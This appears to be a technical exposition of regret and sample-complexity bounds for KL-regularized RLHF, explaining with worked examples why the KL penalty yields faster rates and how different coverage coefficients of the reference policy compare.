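# KL-Regularized Regret Bounds for RLHF and the Coverage of the Reference Policy

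## What learning problem do these bounds describe?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a pretrained language model so that its responses suit the people who use it. People or automatic checkers score the model's answers to prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because maximizing the score alone tends to produce poor responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that maximizes a reward for safety, which tends to refuse to answer at all. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

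Since 2024, several papers have shown that this penalty also speeds up learning, provided the learner's score includes the penalty. The proofs differ in their assumptions about the starting model, mainly in whether it must already give some probability to good responses.

### One prompt, one response, one rating

The papers model training as a contextual bandit. In each of T rounds, a prompt x arrives at random from a fixed distribution. The learner has a policy π, such as a language model, that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. It samples one response a and sees a rating equal to the response's true average reward R(x, a), a number between 0 and 1, plus random noise. It may then revise the policy before the next round. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the bandit's context,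 the response as its action, and a single score for the whole response as its reward. Nothing the learner does affects which prompt comes next, so the basic model leaves out conversations in which an early answer changes the later questions.

Learning only from the rating of the chosen response, without ratings for the others, is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who can pull only one arm at a time on slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". With this feedback, the obvious strategy of always picking the option with the best average so far can fail. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) compares two learners that use this strategy. The total loss stays bounded, however long the game lasts, for the learner that sees every option's reward after each round, but it can grow in proportion to time for the one that sees only the reward of the option it picked. After an unlucky first rating,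 the second learner may drop a good option and never try it again, so it never discovers the mistake. Ordinary bandit algorithms therefore explore by sometimes trying options that look worse but about which they know little.

Theorists measure learning efficiency by regret or sample complexity. Reward regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the policy in use. Sample complexity is the number of rated responses a learner needs to produce a policy within ε of the optimum. A regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity bound. Regret of √T over T rounds averages 1/√T per round, which falls to ε once T reaches 1/ε². Regret of log T averages (log T)/T per round, which falls to ε after roughly 1/ε rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, √T regret requires 10,000 rounds and log T regret requires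 about 650.

### The penalty and the policy it favours

The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model from which training starts, usually one that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy π from it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if π ever gives a response that π_ref rules out completely. The regularized objective subtracts it from the reward:

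J(π) = expected reward − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref),

with the KL term averaged over prompts. A large η means a weak penalty. Many papers write the penalty's coefficient as β, so that η = 1/β, and the letters are easy to trip over: Xiong and colleagues use η for the coefficient itself, and the 0.1 in their experiments is η = 10 in the notation above. Nor does the number mean much without the scale of the reward. Stretch all rewards tenfold while keeping β fixed, and the effect is the same as raising η tenfold.

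The policy that maximizes J has a closed form, and the derivation takes three lines. For one prompt, put both terms under the same average:

J(π) = (1/η) Σ_a π(a) log( π_ref(a) exp(ηR(a)) / π(a) ).

The products π_ref(a) exp(ηR(a)) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(ηR(a)) / Z.

Substituting Z π*(a) for the product gives

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π*).

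A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the objective's value there is (1/η) log Z. With many prompts, the same argument applies to each separately.

The last line also shows that a learner using another policy π loses exactly (1/η) KL(π‖π*). The new bounds control KL-regularized regret, which is the sum over rounds of the difference between J(π*) and J of the policy in use. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) and the other papers in the series define it this way. The regret therefore adds up how far each round's policy is from π*, not how far it is from the best response.

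A small example shows how different those two targets can be. A prompt has four possible responses, A to D. The reference policy strongly favours the worst response and gives the best a probability of 0.001.

| | π_ref | Reward | π* at η = 5 | π* at η = 10 | π* at η = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.036 | below 0.001 |
| Response B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.027 | below 0.001 |
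| Response C | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.054 | below 0.001 |
| Response D | 0.001 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.884 | 0.9996 |
| Expected reward | 0.0235 | | 0.180 | 0.916 | 0.9998 |
| KL from π_ref (nats) | 0 | | 0.56 | 5.94 | 6.90 |
| Value J(π*) | | | 0.068 | 0.322 | 0.655 |

At η = 5 the four products are 0.9, 0.245, 0.110 and 0.148, so Z is about 1.40. The optimal policy gives D a probability of only 0.106 and still answers A most of the time. Its expected reward is 0.18 out of a possible 1. At η = 20 it gives D nearly all the probability. The change is abrupt because the reward enters through an exponential. The odds of D against A start at 1 to 900 and grow by a factor of e^η, so the two answers are equally likely at η = log 900, about 6.8.

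A policy that always answers D has zero reward regret, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 1000 = 6.91 nats. At η = 5, this gives a penalty of 1.38. Since the policy's reward is 1, its objective is −0.38, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.0235. Whether the regularized optimum usually gives good answers therefore depends on η and on how much probability the reference policy already gave to those answers.

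### What the learner fits, and to what feedback

There are too many possible prompts and responses for the learner to keep a separate average rating for each pair, so it fits a reward function from some chosen class to the ratings it has seen. The proofs assume realizability, which means that the true reward R belongs to that class. Xiong and colleagues take rewards that are linear in d known features of the prompt and response. Zhao and colleagues take a finite list of candidate functions, and their bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the realizability assumption and lets ζ stand for the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the class. Its regret bound then gains a term of order ηTζ², which grows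 linearly with T. With η = 10 and ζ = 0.05, this term adds 0.025 per round, up to a constant, and soon becomes much larger than a term that grows like log T. The optimum π* does not change, because it depends on the true reward and not on the learner's class. But ζ is a worst case over everything the model could write, and a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text can be badly wrong on strange text.

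Feedback can be absolute or comparative. Absolute feedback scores a single response. As examples, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, cite NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, whose labelers scored responses on five attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, and the right-or-wrong marks that mathematics problems allow. Comparison feedback records which of two responses a rater prefers. It is usually related to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the first response wins with probability σ(R(a₁) − R(a₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). In the example, D beats A only 73% of the time, and B beats A 55% of the time. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, but the absolute level isn't needed, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every product by the same factor, which Z cancels. As Wang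 and colleagues note, the objective and π* are the same under ratings and Bradley–Terry comparisons, and only the estimation of R changes. Estimating R from comparisons can require many samples. In the 2024 bounds of Zhao and colleagues, the sample size carries a factor e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is 2.7 for rewards up to 1 and about 22,000 for rewards up to 10, because a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain provides very little information.

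### The rate to beat

In ordinary bandits, which have no KL penalty, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem with K options and T rounds. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) attributes this result to Auer and colleagues. Some algorithms match this bound up to constants.

The square root comes from noise. Telling apart two responses whose rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² ratings, and each mistaken choice loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. A smaller Δ makes the responses harder to tell apart but also makes each mistake smaller, and the loss over T rounds can never exceed ΔT. The loss is largest when these two limits are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where it is about √T. The same reasoning gives a sample count of about 1/ε².

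The dependence on K comes from a separate source, the bandit feedback. *Stochastic One-Sided Full-Information Bandit* (2019) shows that a learner who sees every option's reward faces a lower bound of √(T log K) instead of √(KT). A language model has far more possible responses than anyone could try, so useful bounds require structure in the reward function or help from the reference policy.

Ordinary bandit algorithms already achieve regret of order log T when the best option leads by a fixed margin. The √T rate describes the worst case, in which the margin can be arbitrarily small. With the KL penalty, regret can be logarithmic regardless of the margin. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove a bound of order ηK log² T for the single-prompt case. They also show that the worst case returns to roughly √(KT) once η exceeds about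 √(T/K), because the penalty is then too weak, relative to the length of training, to make a difference.

The first finite-sample analysis of the regularized problem found no such gain. Xiong and colleagues formulated RLHF as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty and comparison feedback, and proposed an algorithm with two policies. The first plays the closed-form optimum for the current reward estimate. The second, the "enhancer", chooses responses that differ from the first policy's in the directions where the estimate is least certain, without straying too far. With d reward features, the algorithm needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms and a factor that grows with the range of the rewards, to produce at least one policy within ε of π*. Its regret is of order d√T. Neither result requires the reference policy to be good at finding high-reward responses, which was an advance,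 but both have the same dependence on ε and T that one would expect without the penalty.

The reason lies in the proof. Let R̂ be the estimated reward and π̂ the policy that the closed form builds from it. Xiong and colleagues start from an exact identity, which for one prompt reads

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[R − R̂] − E_π̂[R − R̂] − (1/η) KL(π*‖π̂),

where E_π denotes an average over responses from π. They bound the first two terms with the standard tools for linear bandits, and the result is proportional to the size of the reward error. An error in an estimated average shrinks like 1/√n after n ratings, so reaching ε takes about 1/ε² of them. The third term is negative and could only have helped. It appears in their final regret bound, subtracted from the √T term, and no step of the argument puts it to use. Zhao and colleagues made this diagnosis in 2024: in their simplified version of the older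 argument, the KL terms drop out at the first inequality, and what remains is a bound linear in the reward error, multiplied by a coefficient for how well the reference policy covers other policies.

The example shows how much this overstates the shortfall. Suppose that at η = 5 the learner has every reward right except D's, which it puts at 0.9. Its policy then gives D a probability of 0.067, where π* gives 0.106. The first two terms of the identity come to 0.0106 − 0.0067 = 0.0039, and subtracting the KL term of 0.0021 leaves a true shortfall of 0.0018. Adding the sizes of the two error terms and ignoring the KL term gives a bound of 0.0173, nearly ten times too large. If the learner's error on D shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, the bound falls from 0.0173 to 0.0095, while the true shortfall falls from 0.0018 to 0.0005.

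## Why can a KL penalty speed up learning?

In the last example, halving the error on D cut the true shortfall by more than a factor of three. A shortfall that shrinks this way is roughly proportional to the square of the error. The fast rates all depend on this quadratic relationship, which follows from the closed form of the optimal policy.

### From reward error to squared reward error

A learner with the estimate R̂ plays the policy π̂ that is proportional to π_ref exp(ηR̂). By the KL identity derived earlier, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, also proves, it loses

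J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*).

Write δ(a) = R̂(a) − R(a) for the error on response a. Both policies reweight the same reference policy, so π_ref cancels from their ratio, and log(π̂(a)/π*(a)) = ηδ(a) − log(Ẑ/Z), where Ẑ is the normalizing sum for R̂. Averaging over π̂ and dividing by η gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[δ] − (1/η) log(Ẑ/Z).

Each term on the right is roughly proportional to the error, but their difference is much smaller. To see why, let the estimate slide from the truth to R̂ along R_s = R + sδ, with s running from 0 to 1, and let π_s, Z_s and L(s) be the matching policy, normalizing sum and loss. As s grows, (1/η) log Z_s changes at the rate E_π_s[δ], and E_π_s[δ] itself changes at the rate η Var_π_s(δ), where Var is the variance of the error over responses drawn from π_s. Since L(s) = s E_π_s[δ] − (1/η) log(Z_s/Z), its slope is

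L′(s) = E_π_s[δ] + ηs Var_π_s(δ) − E_π_s[δ] = ηs Var_π_s(δ).

The first-order terms cancel. By the mean value theorem, the total loss L(1) equals the slope at some point γ between 0 and 1:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = γη Var_π_γ(δ) ≤ η E_π_γ[δ²].

This is the central lemma of the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues. Their statement of the equality omits the factor γ, which their proof includes, but the inequality holds either way. The policy π_γ lies between the learner's policy and the optimal one. For small errors, the loss is close to (η/2) Var(δ), with the variance taken under π*. An error that is the same for every response causes no loss, because the formula uses only the variance of the error.

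The cancellation occurs because π* maximizes a smooth objective, so a small change in the policy lowers it very little. An error of size δ changes the policy by an amount proportional to ηδ, and the loss grows with the square of that change. Without the penalty, the objective is expected reward, which is linear in the policy's probabilities. It is maximized by giving one response probability 1, and a tiny change in the estimate can change which response that is.

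### An example with two responses

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probability ½ each, η = 2, and the better response's true reward is higher by 0.5. The optimal policy then chooses the better response with probability 0.731.

| Estimated lead | Probability of the better response | Loss in J, with penalty | Loss in reward, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.802 | 0.0069 | 0 |
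| 0.6 | 0.769 | 0.0018 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.450 | 0.0875 | 0.5 |

Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the loss almost fourfold. The variance formula is consistent with this. For an error of 0.2, (η/2) Var(δ) is between 0.0063 and 0.0079 for every policy between π* and π̂.

The unpenalized learner does better in the first two rows because it only has to rank the responses correctly. But if it ranks them wrongly, it loses the full lead, however small the error in its estimate. The difference matters most when the responses are nearly tied, which is the case that produces the √T rate in ordinary bandits. Suppose the true lead is 0.05 and the estimate is −0.05. The unpenalized learner loses 0.05, and the penalized one loses 0.0025. If the lead and the estimate are both ten times smaller, the losses are 0.005 and 0.000025, so the first falls tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

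### Where the older proofs lost the square

In the present notation, the exact identity from which Xiong and colleagues start reads

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[δ] − E_π*[δ] − (1/η) KL(π*‖π̂).

Discarding the KL term only partly explains the slow rate. The difference between the two averages equals (1/η) times the sum of KL(π̂‖π*) and KL(π*‖π̂), so it is of second order. Dropping the KL term roughly doubles the bound, from 0.0018 to 0.0039 in the four-response example, but does not change its rate.

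A proof loses this rate when it treats the two averages separately. Some proofs bound each average by the absolute size of the error, which gave 0.0173 in that example. Others add a bonus to the estimate so that it never falls below the truth, drop −E_π*[δ] because it is then at most zero, and bound the rest by twice the bonus. Both bounds are proportional to the error. Restoring the KL term at that point would only subtract a second-order term from a first-order one, so a sharper proof has to keep all the terms together.

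For a learner with n ratings of responses from the reference policy π_ref, Zhao and colleagues write the older bound as 2C times the average absolute error under π_ref. C is the largest factor by which any policy's probability for a response can exceed π_ref's. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error, which is of order 1/√n. The bound is therefore of order C/√n, and bringing it down to ε takes about C²/ε² ratings.

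### From squared error to 1/ε and log T

The square helps because statistical estimates are already good in squared error. The mean of n noisy ratings has an expected squared error proportional to 1/n. A similar result holds for a reward function that the learner picks by least squares from N candidates. Since R̂ fits the ratings at least as well as the true R does, expanding the squares gives

Σ δᵢ² ≤ 2 Σ δᵢ × noiseᵢ,

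with both sums over the n rated responses. The noise has mean zero, so positive and negative terms on the right largely offset each other. With high probability the right side is at most of order √(log N × Σ δᵢ²), even after allowing for the learner's choice among N functions. A quantity that is at most a constant times √(log N) times its own square root can be no larger than order log N. The total squared error on the data therefore stays bounded however many ratings arrive, and the average per rating falls like (log N)/n. With a million candidates, rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the constants of Zhao and colleagues put the total at no more than about 306.

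If the squared error under π_γ is also of this order, the loss is about η(log N)/n, and n ≈ η(log N)/ε ratings reduce it to ε. A bound linear in the error gives (log N)/ε² instead. The two counts are equal at ε = 1/η, so the penalty saves ratings only when ε < 1/η. Ignoring log N and constants, at ε = 0.01 the counts are 1,000 and 10,000 for η = 10, and both are 10,000 for η = 100. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than the smaller of the two counts on every problem, up to constants.

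Suppose the squared error after t rounds is about 1/t. The loss in round t is then about η/t, and since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is close to log T, the regret over T rounds is about η log T. A loss of 1/√t per round would instead add up to about 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/t is 9.8 and the sum of 1/√t is 199.

A real learner gets ratings only for the responses it chooses, so its error on a response depends on how often it has chosen that response. Ji and colleagues analyze this for K options and a single prompt. After the learner chooses an option N times, the squared error of that option's average rating is about 1/N. Over the whole run, these squared errors add up to about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N for each option, and to at most about K log T for all K options. Their algorithm also adds a bonus whose square contains a factor of log T, which makes the bound ηK log² T.

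One step of that proof takes more care than in ordinary bandits. The regret averages over the options the policy might have chosen, while the sums count only the options it did choose. The standard inequality allows a gap of order √T between the two, which is harmless when the regret is also of order √T but here would be much larger than the logarithm. Ji and colleagues show that the gap is small enough by sorting the possible runs by the size of the accumulated error and using an inequality that depends on the variance. For general reward functions, the 2025 bound of Zhao and colleagues replaces K with the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier data can still be wrong about a new response.

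The argument about noise that explained √T gives the same result. Telling apart two responses with a gap of Δ still takes about 1/Δ² ratings, but each mistake now adds about ηΔ² to the regret instead of Δ, so the total is about η whatever the gap. This holds only while ηΔ is small, because when ηΔ is large the policy is nearly deterministic and each mistake again adds about Δ. With K options and T rounds, the hardest gap to resolve is about √(K/T), so ηΔ reaches 1 for that gap at η = √(T/K), where the regret returns to its ordinary size.

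Ji and colleagues checked this in a simulation with four options and a million rounds, recording the worst regret across many reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With η between 5 and 500, its growth slowed over the run, more so for smaller η.

### Why the gain took so long to appear

KL penalties were common in reinforcement learning long before these proofs. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Zhao and colleagues note that Neu and colleagues, who brought these methods into one framework in 2017, left open whether the bonus has a statistical justification.

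Much of the later work measured success by reward alone. The penalty may steady training, but Ji and colleagues point out that a learner judged this way still needs on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case. Other work studied how fast an optimizer converges when it has good estimates. *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) obtained a sample count of order 1/ε for strongly convex regularizers, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and 1/ε² for convex regularizers in general. Zhao and colleagues object that this result assumes unbiased value estimates with uniformly bounded errors, whereas a learner that must explore usually has biased estimates. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same improvement for a different family of algorithms, again from strong convexity. So the gain comes from the penalty's strong convexity,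 which the KL divergence shares with several other penalties.

*Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Fontaine, Berthet and Perchet, 2018) is an early study of bandits with a KL penalty toward a trusted baseline policy. It shows that when similar contexts are grouped together, the estimation error within each group can fall like (log² T)/T. The optimal policy must stay away from the boundary of the set of distributions, where some option has probability zero, and the bound contains the inverse fourth power of the policy's distance from that boundary. A single option with an optimal probability of 0.001 contributes a factor of about 10¹², and a language model gives most possible responses a far lower probability than 0.001.

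Ji and colleagues credit *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) with the first fast rate for the regularized objective. Its setting is a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the next state, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The learner first explores without regard to reward. It trains a policy to reach each state at each step, then uses a mixture of these policies to gather data on how actions change the state. It then computes the best entropy-regularized policy for the estimated process. This takes on the order of H⁸S⁴A/(ελ) episodes, where λ is the weight on entropy and corresponds to 1/η. The proof uses the same curvature. The log of a sum of exponentials is smooth, so the loss at each step is at most a constant times the largest squared error over actions.

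Tiapkin and colleagues also explain why this does not contradict the slower rate for plain reward. The entropy bonus changes a policy's value by order λH. A learner who wants plain reward within ε of the optimum must therefore set λ to about ε/H, which brings the count back to order 1/ε².

A good reference policy improves this trade-off. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) fits a policy to N expert demonstrations and then penalizes the KL divergence from it. The expert's divergence from the fitted policy falls like 1/N, so λ can grow in proportion to εN while the penalty on the expert's policy stays of order ε. The number of episodes needed, of order 1/(ελ), then becomes of order 1/(ε²N). This is still the slower 1/ε² rate, but a thousand demonstrations can reduce the number of further episodes by up to a factor of about a thousand.

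Bounding the largest error over all actions is reasonable when the learner can try every action, but it can't try every response a language model could give. The lemma of Zhao and colleagues needs only the average squared error under π_γ, but the responses the learner has rated may come from a very different policy. In the four-response example at η = 5, suppose again that the estimate for D is 0.1 too low. Under the reference policy, which produces D once in a thousand responses, the average squared error is 0.00001. Under π_γ, which produces D between 7% and 11% of the time, it is 70 to 110 times as large. A learner that rates only the reference policy's responses could therefore have a very small error on its own data and still have a loss far above the fast rate.

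## What does it mean for a reference policy to cover good responses?

For one prompt, the ratio between another policy π and the reference policy limits how much larger the learner's average squared error can be under π:

E_π[δ²] = Σ_a π_ref(a) × (π(a)/π_ref(a)) × δ(a)² ≤ C × E_ref[δ²],

where E_ref is an average over responses from π_ref, and C is the largest value of π(a)/π_ref(a). If π makes no response more than C times as likely as π_ref does, then moving from π_ref to π multiplies the average squared error by at most C. Papers call such a number a coverage or concentrability coefficient, and a smaller one means better coverage.

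Strictly, coverage is a property of the distribution that produced the rated responses. The papers usually take that distribution to be π_ref, so the same policy generates the data and defines the KL penalty. They define coverage in several ways, and a reference policy can have good coverage under one definition and poor coverage under another.

### Ratios between policies

Global policy coverage, C_GL, is the largest value of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all policies, prompts and responses. It is the C in the older bound from the previous section. For any response, some policy gives it with probability 1, so C_GL is 1 divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives to any response. In the four-response example, C_GL is 1/0.001 = 1,000.

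With K possible responses, the smallest probability is at most 1/K, so C_GL is at least K. If responses are 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, K is about 10^470, and C_GL is at least that large for any language model. A bound that contains C_GL is therefore useful only when there are few possible responses.

One remedy is to consider fewer policies. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, take the largest ratio only over policies whose KL divergence from π_ref, averaged over prompts, is at most some radius ρ. This is local coverage, C_ρ, and it can never exceed C_GL. The penalty is what makes it relevant. A policy π that maximizes the regularized objective for an estimated reward R̂ must do at least as well on that objective as π_ref, whose own penalty is zero:

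E_π[R̂] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[R̂].

Rearranging gives KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ η(E_π[R̂] − E_ref[R̂]). If the estimates lie between −B and B, the right side is at most 2ηB, which is the radius Song and colleagues use. For estimates between 0 and 1, a radius of η is enough.

A KL ball limits ratios only loosely, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio while coverage depends on its largest value. Song and colleagues note that the ratio for a response can be as large as exp(ρ/π(a)). Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of 10^−40, and π gives it 1%. The ratio is 10^38, but the KL divergence is only 0.87 nats. Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further, since a policy can depart very far from π_ref on rare prompts while adding little to the average KL divergence.

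In the running example at η = 5, the radius 2ηB is 10 nats. A policy that always answers D is 6.91 nats from π_ref, so the ball contains every policy and C_ρ is 1,000, the same as C_GL. Reducing the radius to 5 lowers C_ρ only to 797. Even at a radius of 0.56, the distance of π* from π_ref, C_ρ is still 139.

### Differences between reward functions

The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues also defines coverage without mentioning any policy except π_ref. Their coefficient D² is the smallest number for which every pair of candidate reward functions R₁ and R₂, and every prompt and response, satisfy

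(R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a))² ≤ D² × E_ref[(R₁ − R₂)²],

where the average on the right is over prompts as well as responses. If D² is small, two candidates that nearly agree on the reference policy's responses must nearly agree everywhere. Applied to the estimate and the true reward, this turns a small average error into a small error on every response. In the running example D² is 1,000, so the earlier average squared error of 0.00001 allows a squared error of at most 0.01 on any response, which is exactly the squared error on D.

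The value of 1,000 holds in the tabular case, where the learner knows nothing about how rewards relate to each other. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) derive the general formula in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* by choosing two functions that differ at a single prompt and response. This is the worst pair because any further difference would only raise the average on the right. The ratio of the two sides is then 1 divided by the probability of seeing that prompt with that response, and D² is the largest such ratio.

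The formula includes the probability of the prompt, which the policy ratios leave out. Suppose there were 100 equally likely prompts, each with the same response probabilities and rewards as the running example. C_GL would still be 1,000, but the tabular D² would be 100,000, because each prompt accounts for a hundredth of the data and ratings for one prompt give no information about the others.

Knowledge about the rewards lowers D². Suppose the learner in the single-prompt example knows that C's reward is always half of D's. Two candidates that differ by δ on D then differ by δ/2 on C, which the reference policy produces nine times as often. The average squared difference is at least 0.001δ² + 0.009(δ/2)² = 0.00325δ², so D² falls from 1,000 to 308. A policy ratio depends only on probabilities, so it cannot reflect this knowledge.

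Comparison feedback doesn't change when a constant is added to all the rewards for a prompt, so it needs a different version of the condition. Zhao and colleagues subtract a shift b(x) from the difference on the left, and replace the average square on the right with the variance of R₁ − R₂ over responses from π_ref, averaged over prompts. The shift may depend on the pair of functions but must be the same for every response to a prompt. Read literally, their definition lets the shift vary with the response, which would make the condition trivial, but their linear example shows what they intend. If b is the average difference under π_ref, the tabular coefficient in the running example is 999. The best choice of b, halfway between the largest and smallest differences, lowers it to 278.

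### The optimal policy and the best responses

Single-policy coverage concerns only the regularized optimum:

C_cov(π*) = sup π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x),

where the supremum is over prompts and responses. The notation comes from Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. The ratio equals exp(ηR(x, a))/Z(x), so for each prompt it is largest at the best response. In the running example at η = 5, this is 0.106/0.001, or about 106.

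A small C_cov(π*) ensures that an error that is small on the data is also small under π*, but it does not ensure that the error is small under the policy the learner plays. For example, suppose two responses have equal rewards and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. Then π* equals π_ref, and C_cov(π*) is 1, the best possible value. If the learner overestimates the reward of the rare response by 0.5, then at η = 10 it chooses that response 13% of the time, and the average squared error under its own policy is about 129 times the error on the data. Underestimating a response's reward is less dangerous because it only makes the learner choose that response less often.

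*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the focus on π* with the reward-level approach. For each prompt and response, it takes the worst pair of reward functions, as in D², and averages the resulting ratios over responses from π*. In the tabular case with one prompt, this average is Σ_a π*(a)/π_ref(a), which is 117 in the running example, with response D contributing 106.

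None of these coefficients directly measures how often π_ref gives a best response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as

E_x[1/π_ref(best responses | x)],

where the best responses to a prompt are all those with the maximum reward. For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples from π_ref until a best response appears, and so a search cost. It doesn't depend on η. In the example it is 1,000.

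Averaging the reciprocals gives hard prompts great weight. If π_ref answers one prompt correctly half the time and another once in a thousand tries, its average success rate is about 25%, but its response coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501. A single prompt that it never answers correctly makes the response coverage infinite.

Response coverage has an advantage for language because it adds up the probabilities of equally good wordings of an answer. If a correct answer has 1,000 wordings, each with probability one in a million, response coverage is 1,000, while C_GL is at least a million. But response coverage ignores responses that are almost as good as the best, so a common response with a reward of 0.99 does not count if a rare one has a reward of 1. Response coverage therefore works better with right-or-wrong marks than with graded ratings.

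### The automatic limit on likelihood ratios

The KL penalty supplies some coverage whatever the reference policy is. Take any reward function f with values between 0 and 1, and let π_f be the policy that would be optimal if f were the true reward. From the closed form,

π_f(a)/π_ref(a) = exp(ηf(a)) / Z_f.

The numerator lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z_f, because it is the average of exp(ηf) over responses from π_ref. The ratio therefore lies between e^−η and e^η. This is the central lemma of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It holds for every prompt and response, and for any f in this range, accurate or not, so it holds for π*, for the policy a learner builds from its estimate, and for all the policies between them that appear in the squared-error bound.

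Wu and colleagues conclude that every candidate optimum gives positive probability to exactly the responses that π_ref can produce, so it is random whenever π_ref is. They also conclude that its probability ratio to π_ref cannot exceed a fixed limit. In an ordinary bandit, the candidates are usually deterministic policies, and the ratio between two of them can be infinite. The same limit holds when raters' preferences do not come from any reward function. The optimum is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies, each with a KL penalty, compete to have their responses preferred.

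For a response with reference probability p, the largest ratio that any candidate reaches is

e^η / (1 − p + p e^η),

which it attains when f is 1 on that response and 0 on all others. This is at most e^η and at most 1/p. For D at η = 5, it is 129, compared with e^5 = 148. The errors in the running example therefore grow by a factor of at most 129 for any policy the learner might build, even though C_GL is 1,000 and the KL ball of radius 10 gives no improvement on that.

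How much the limit helps depends on η:

| η | e^η | C_cov(π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 148 | 106 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 884 |
| 20 | 485 million | 1,000 |

At η = 1, π_ref covers π* very well, but only because π* barely differs from π_ref, which almost always gives the worst answer. So a small C_cov(π*) means that π_ref covers π*, but π* may still be a poor policy. As η grows, the upper limit on C_cov(π*) soon becomes too loose to be useful, and C_cov(π*) approaches 1/π_ref(D), the response coverage. If rewards range from 0 to B instead of 0 to 1, the limit is e^(ηB). Foster and colleagues state their lower bounds in terms of the smaller of C_cov(π*) and e^(ηB), which is always C_cov(π*) because of this limit.

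### Which conditions imply which

The coefficients have these values in the running example at η = 5, with no restriction on the reward functions where D² is concerned:

| Coefficient | What it ranges over | Worst case or average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coverage C_GL | All policies | Worst prompt and response | 1,000 |
| Local coverage C_ρ, ρ = 10 | Policies within 10 nats of π_ref | Worst prompt and response | 1,000 |
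| D² for ratings | Pairs of reward functions | Worst error relative to average error under π_ref | 1,000 |
| D² for comparisons | Pairs of reward functions, up to a shift | Worst error relative to average variance under π_ref | 278 |
| Single-policy coverage C_cov(π*) | π* | Worst prompt and response | 106 |
| D² averaged over π* | Pairs of reward functions | Worst pair, then average over π* | 117 |
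| Response coverage | Best responses | Average over prompts | 1,000 |

Many of the values equal 1,000 because D is both the best and the rarest response. If C and D swapped rewards, C_GL and D² for ratings would stay at 1,000, but response coverage would fall to 111 and C_cov(π*) would fall to about 60.

For rewards between 0 and 1, π* is within η nats of π_ref, so the policy ratios satisfy C_cov(π*) ≤ C_ρ ≤ C_GL whenever ρ is at least η. Good global coverage therefore implies good local coverage, which implies good coverage of π*. Response coverage is also at most C_GL, because the best responses to any prompt together are at least as probable as the rarest response.

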